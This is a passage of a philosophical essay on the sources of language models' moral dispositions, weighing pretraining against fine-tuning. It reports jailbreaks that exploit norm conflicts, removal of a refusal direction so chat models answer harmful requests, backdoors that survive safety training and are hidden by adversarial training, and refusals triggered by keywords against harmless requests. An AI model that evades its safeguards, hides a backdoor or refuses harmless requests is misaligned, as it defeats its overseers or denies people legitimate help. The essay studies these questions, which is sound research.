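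Biologists distinguish permissive causes, which trigger a result, from instructive causes, which shape it. This distinction seems to fit the contrast between post-training and pretraining. *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction* (Calcott, 2017) describes how a simple permissive switch, such as the presence of a particular protein, can trigger the formation of an entire body part. If post-training is the switch and pretraining provides the instructions, then pretraining built most of the model's moral disposition.

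Calcott makes the distinction more exact by using the philosopher James Woodward's idea of causal specificity. According to Weber (2017), in *Causal Selection vs Causal Parity in Biology*, a cause is specific if it has many possible states, each leads to one state of the effect, and not too many of them lead to the same one. For example, opening a piano's lid makes any tune possible, but the choice of keys determines which tune is played.

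By this test, post-training is more than a switch, because the choice of SFT data determined a model's stance on immigration in Bhatia and colleagues' experiments. Each stage seems to shape different aspects of conduct. Pretraining text largely determines which acts a model can recognise as cruel, and fine-tuning data can determine which side it takes in a dispute.

Concepts also don't determine a model's behaviour on their own, because a model that recognises cruelty can either avoid it or take part in it.

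### Links from concepts to conduct

A concept lets a model recognise a stimulus, and a disposition connects that stimulus to a response. Changing that connection changes the model's conduct, even if the concept stays the same. This is roughly what happened when Reblitz-Richardson removed OLMo 3's refusals and its moral judgements stayed almost as accurate. On this view, a model can judge an act wrong and then do it, as OLMo 3 did with the hospital waiting times, because the concept is only weakly connected to the model's own choice.

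But a link to refusal has no moral content of its own. Labunets trained a model to refuse harmless chemistry questions, which required such a link but no moral concern. Refusing to help a poisoner is a moral response only if something like recognition of harm triggers the refusal. If the word "poison" triggered it instead, the model would still refuse the poisoner, but it would also refuse a parent who asked whether bleach is a poison because their child had swallowed some.

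A moral disposition therefore depends causally on both the concept and the link. The two may overlap, since removing refusal made moral judgements considerably less accurate in Llama 3.1, though not in OLMo 3. The link may also be spread across many parts of the model rather than being a single connection that a researcher could cut. Yang and colleagues found that DPO reduced toxicity through small shifts in most of a model's MLP units, and honesty or fairness could depend on equally scattered changes.

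### The whole system, including the prompt and the persona

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that post-training elicits and refines one of them, the Assistant. A person talking to an AI assistant is then talking to something roughly like a character in a story the model generates. On this view, honesty or malice belongs to the character, as Iago's malice belongs to Iago and not to the actor. Anthropic's *Persona selection model*, a shorter version, adds that human-like behaviour seems to emerge by default, without developers having to work to instill it.

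The best argument for looking at the whole system is that a model's behavior can change greatly while its weights stay the same. Pythia 12B refused far more harmful requests after an introduction that described a polite assistant. *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale* (2026) lists system prompts (a developer's standing instructions, placed before the conversation) and external software among the current ways to make models check their work or admit uncertainty. The project instead tried to train these tendencies into the weights of small models, using several teacher models with different personalities. The result was negative, and Qwen3-1.7B scored 15.8 points lower on one of the tests. These tendencies are working habits rather than moral dispositions, but they show that a stable tendency may depend on something outside the weights.

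A model's harmlessness could depend on its system prompt, just as some dispositions of ordinary objects depend on their surroundings. Sydney Shoemaker's front-door key is a well-known example. If someone replaces the lock, the key can no longer open the door, although nothing in the key has changed. Jennifer McKitrick adds vulnerability and visibility. These are counterexamples to the view, held by many philosophers, that a disposition belongs to the object alone, so that two exact duplicates under the same laws of nature must have the same dispositions.

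One reply is that the key only ever had a disposition to open locks of a certain type, which it still has. Similarly, the weights could have a fixed disposition to act well under one prompt and badly under another. Both descriptions imply the same behavior, but the second makes clearer what someone gets by downloading the weights without the prompt.

Other parts of a system can make a model seem to have a disposition that it lacks. Philosophers call this mimicking. In David Lewis's example, a styrofoam dish isn't fragile, but someone who hates styrofoam tears it apart whenever he hears it being struck. Similarly, a separate filter that deletes harmful answers would make a model that complies with harmful requests look harmless. The product would be safe while the filter worked, but the model would have no disposition to refuse.

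*Are we aligning the model or just its mask* points out that the persona view also leaves open how much of a model's behaviour the persona explains. Kauvar, in *Circuit Vignette*, describes the Assistant as the character that post-training shapes and makes the default. If the weights produce this character without any system prompt, its causal basis is in the weights, presumably in many linked concepts. The persona is then a useful description of those concepts and links as a group, not a separate place where the disposition could reside.

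### Too shallow to count

Millière (2025) argues in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* that current training gives models only shallow behavioural dispositions. Developers want assistants to be helpful, honest and harmless, but these norms can conflict, as when a user asks for help with something dangerous. Many jailbreaks exploit this conflict by making helpfulness seem more important, such as when they present a dangerous request as teaching material.

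People face such conflicts too. To describe how they can resolve them, Millière uses the philosopher W. D. Ross's distinction between prima facie duties and what a person ought to do all things considered. A prima facie duty, such as keeping a promise, carries some weight but can give way to a stronger one, such as preventing a serious accident. What the person ought to do all things considered depends on weighing these duties in the situation. People often respond from habit or emotion, but they can notice a conflict, stop and deliberate. An employee who gets an urgent call asking for a password can ask what would happen if the caller were lying, and whether there is a safer way to help.

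According to Millière, ordinary language models have no such process. Preference tuning strengthens particular responses to particular kinds of prompt, and when these responses conflict, the model gives whichever one the prompt's wording activates most strongly. Developers can train a model to resist each new attack, but this doesn't prepare it for later attacks.

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. For these steps to supply the missing deliberation, Millière argues, a model must reliably notice conflicts between norms, judge how much each norm matters in the situation, resolve the conflict on principle, and act on the result. DeepSeek R1 did not meet these requirements in early 2025. It sometimes wrote down a safety concern in its reasoning just before it gave a harmful answer. Millière's example conversations show that such failures happen, but not how often.

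He is more hopeful about OpenAI's deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety policies. It reduced both harmful answers and mistaken refusals in o1. But in a test with the most effective jailbreaks, 28% of attacks on o1 succeeded.

Millière defines alignment by behaviour so that he doesn't have to settle what it would take for a model to have moral values, and he stops short of concluding that models have no moral disposition. Inferring that from "shallow" alignment requires the further premise that a disposition counts as moral only if its owner can weigh reasons. This premise seems too strong. Someone who pulls a child out of the road without thinking has shown a good disposition, and a person who had to deliberate first might seem to have a worse one.

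Part of Millière's charge of shallowness also conflicts with his own proposals. He calls preference tuning shallow partly because it leaves unwanted capacities in place, but he later argues against erasing dangerous knowledge, because that knowledge has good uses and a model may need it to recognise a harmful request. A pharmacist isn't less trustworthy for knowing which drugs would kill a patient. The argument therefore has to rest on his other claim, that the model's good conduct doesn't extend to unfamiliar prompts.

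How much a model's weakness to clever attacks matters depends on which prompts count. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman propose that an object is disposed to do something if it would do it in a suitable proportion of the relevant cases. Suppose a model refuses 99% of plainly worded harmful requests but only 10% of cleverly disguised ones. It refuses about 98% of all harmful requests if 1% are disguised, but only about 55% if half are. On this account, the model has a disposition to refuse that is strong in ordinary use and weak against skilled attackers. Developers have good reason to worry about those attackers, but the disposition is still real.

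Millière considers the objection that people also fall for manipulation. He replies that they mostly do so when time pressure or stress stops them from deliberating, and that training can make people very resistant. This is plausible, but he doesn't compare people and models on the same attacks. His argument is therefore good support for calling models' moral dispositions unreliable, but weaker support for saying they have none.

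### Does safety training mask a harmful disposition or replace it?

On the simplest analysis of dispositions, a glass is disposed to break when struck if and only if it would break if someone struck it. A glass wrapped in packing material is a problem for this analysis because it wouldn't break but still seems fragile. Philosophers say that the packing masks the glass's disposition. Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, mentions annealing, a heat treatment that glass-blowers use to make a new joint less fragile. Unlike packing, annealing changes the glass itself.

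To ask whether safety training is more like packing or annealing, we first have to specify which harmful disposition it is supposed to act on. There may be no general malice to mask, because the version of GPT-4o without safety training showed none. A tendency to go along with harmful requests is a better candidate, since base models often continue them.

The analogy with packing is imperfect, because safety training changes the model's own weights. Sungho Choi denies that an object can contain something that masks its own disposition, though Randolph Clarke, Michael Fara and others have criticised this view. Choi even denies that the packed glass is disposed to break when struck, and would say instead that it's disposed to break when struck without its packing. By the same reasoning, a safety-trained model has no masked tendency to help criminals, only a tendency to help them if something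 disables its refusals.

This part of the dispute is about words, since both sides predict the same behaviour. The question that experiments can settle is whether the mechanism that produced compliance is still at work, with something else overriding it. Suppose a base model complies when the total of its internal signals is positive, and on a harmful request one component contributes +3. Safety training could bring the total to −2 in two ways:

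| | Original component | New component | Total | Total with new component removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | +3 | none | +3 | +3 |
| Masked | +3 | −5 | −2 | +3 |
| Replaced | −2 | none | −2 | −2 |

The two trained models behave identically, so to tell them apart, a researcher would have to find the components that drive compliance in the base model, check whether they still promote it in the trained model, and see whether removing something else restores compliance.

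Arditi and colleagues removed a single direction in each of 13 chat models, and the models then answered harmful requests, as one would expect if the direction had been masking a tendency to comply. That tendency could be left over from pretraining, but it could also come from fine-tuning, which taught chat models much of their readiness to comply with nearly every request. To decide between these explanations, one would have to follow the same components from the base model to the chat model.

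The toxicity experiments did compare the two models, and the result doesn't fit neatly with either replacement or masking. DPO left the toxic units' weights unchanged, so it didn't replace them. But many of the units became less active, whereas a mask would have left them fully active and blocked their effect later.

Behavioural tests can also help if they examine more than a model's normal conduct. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), which compares language models with Aristotle's account of character, proposes putting a model under sustained pressure and measuring how well its conduct recovers once the pressure is removed. The recovery test must not repeat the prompt or reward cue that originally produced the good conduct. It also needs a control model that behaves equally well in ordinary tests for a different reason, such as an instruction in its prompt or training to respond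 to signs that it is being tested. If only the first model recovers, its good conduct has a more stable basis than the control's. This result would not by itself show whether the model still has an underlying harmful disposition.

The clearest examples of masked dispositions are ones researchers created, because they know what to look for. *Functional Emotion Without Character* cites 2024 experiments on models with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular cue triggers. The behaviour could survive SFT, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, and adversarial training could teach a model to hide it.

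*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning can mask a model's drift towards misaligned conduct. After fine-tuning on data that was 75% harmful, the model drifted by 30 percentage points when it answered immediately, but about 256 tokens of reasoning, often unfinished, hid most of this drift. When at least 90% of the data was harmful, the drift showed even with full reasoning.

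One possible explanation is that reasoning restores the effect of the original safety training, which would make this a true mask. But the harmful examples contained no reasoning, so the model may have learned to misbehave only when it answers directly. Choi prefers this kind of description for the packed glass. Here, though, the two descriptions lead to different predictions. If only the format mattered, replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler should hide the drift about as well. Filler hid some of the drift, though this finding is less certain, and it clearly hid less than the model's own reasoning did. Both explanations are therefore probably partly right. The result is also evidence that a model's reasoning influences its conduct more than a little, at least when no attacker is trying to manipulate it.

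### Which cause counts as the source?

The origin of a disposition is a separate question from its present basis, and it raises an old puzzle about why we single out one cause among many. A forest fire started by a dropped cigarette also needs oxygen, but we call only the cigarette the cause. John Stuart Mill thought there was no scientific ground for such choices. Woodward, in *What Explains Causal Selection?*, quotes Lewis's description of them as "invidious discrimination", but argues that they follow regular patterns and often serve a purpose, such as identifying the best place to intervene.

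Waters (2007), in *Causes that Make a Difference*, looks for a factual basis for the choice. As Weber explains the proposal, an actual difference maker is a cause whose variation within a population accounts for differences in the effect. In classical experiments on fruit flies, many factors could have altered eye colour, but only one gene varied among the flies. That gene was the actual difference maker, and the other factors were only potential ones.

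The same idea applies to training. Suppose developers pretrain one model on text full of moral discussion and another on text without most of it, then give both the same fine-tuning. These invented figures show how often each model refuses harmful requests:

| Pretraining text | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| With moral discussion | 20% | 98% |
| Without most of it | 5% | 40% |

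Fine-tuning accounts for the whole 78-point difference between the first model before and after fine-tuning, because the pretraining text is the same. The two fine-tuned models had the same fine-tuning, so pretraining accounts for the whole 58-point difference between them. Both statements are true because they answer different questions. *Value Drifts* makes the first kind of comparison with real models, and *Alignment Pretraining* makes the second.

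We also can't assign each stage a fixed share of the credit, because each makes the other more effective. The gap between the worst model and the best is 93 points. If we add fine-tuning first, it contributes 35 points and the text contributes 58. If we add the text first, it contributes 15 and fine-tuning contributes 78.

Northcott (2009), in *Is Actual Difference Making Actually Different?*, uses this dependence on the comparison to criticise Waters. He agrees that once someone has chosen a population, the facts determine which cause makes the difference. But the choice of population also determines which causes can vary, so it partly determines which cause makes the difference. For example, lacking a certain protein might also have changed a fly's eye colour, but no fly in the experiment lacked it.

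Anyone can download the base and fine-tuned versions of an open model and compare them, but few groups can afford to pretrain a large model twice. *Causal selection in context* (2025) argues that what scientists try to explain depends partly on which causes their methods can already investigate. If most studies compare a base model with its fine-tuned version, researchers will tend to credit fine-tuning with differences in conduct, however much pretraining contributed.

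A cause can also matter without varying. Weber's example is an experiment by Matthaei and Nirenberg that helped crack the genetic code. They used an artificial RNA made of one repeated base, so its sequence didn't vary, yet biologists describe its role in making the protein as they would any other RNA's. Weber proposes considering the variation that biologically normal interventions could produce, even if none occurred. For language models, the equivalent would be the changes that developers could realistically make. They can change both the pretraining text and the fine-tuning data, so both stages count as sources of the model's moral disposition. A developer who wants to correct a model next week will still reasonably call fine-tuning the cause, because that is the part they can change in time.

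### What the origin implies about a model's values

People often want to know where a model's values came from because the origin might give them a reason to trust or distrust those values. Dale and Saad's *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* examines similar arguments about human values, which challenge their credibility because of how they evolved, and shows that these arguments raise problems for deciding which values an AI system should have. A model that learned its concepts from human writing would inherit any such problem.

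Suppose the people who rated a model's answers worked in a hurry, liked confident answers, and followed company rules that favoured declining medical questions. If the model's moral concepts came from human text and its priorities from these raters, doubts about the raters apply first to the priorities, such as how much honesty matters compared with pleasing the user. They also apply to which requests set off a refusal. They give us little reason to think that the model can't tell a lie from a mistake. Doubts about the pretraining text, for example that a few wealthy countries produced most of it, would apply more directly to the concepts.

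The obvious objection is that a morality consists mostly of priorities. Two nurses who understand loyalty, honesty and harm equally well might discover that a friend has falsified a patient's records, and one might report the friend while the other keeps quiet. Their moral disagreement is entirely about which concern should take priority. If raters set those priorities for a model, it is little comfort that the concepts came from humanity at large. In Baines and colleagues' trading world, a few conflicting examples reversed a model's priorities, though it still explained the old rules correctly.

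This objection is strong, but it assumes that concepts and priorities come from separate sources. People who write about torture also make it clear that torture is worse than rudeness, so a model that learns the concept from their writing probably learns some of the ranking too. The base models Alizadeh and colleagues studied had learned many ordinary judgements of right and wrong, not just the categories. Christian and colleagues found that reward models trained on identical preference data still differed in ways that matched their base models. Even the reward models, which are meant to represent the raters, therefore reflected pretraining as well.

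The raters may also have had less influence on the priorities than the objection supposes. *Value Drifts* found that SFT set most of the models' stances and that common preference datasets changed them less, so the people or models that wrote the SFT answers deserve more scrutiny than the raters. The answers in WildChat came from OpenAI's chat models, so someone who doubts the priorities of a model trained on them would have to ask how OpenAI's models acquired theirs.
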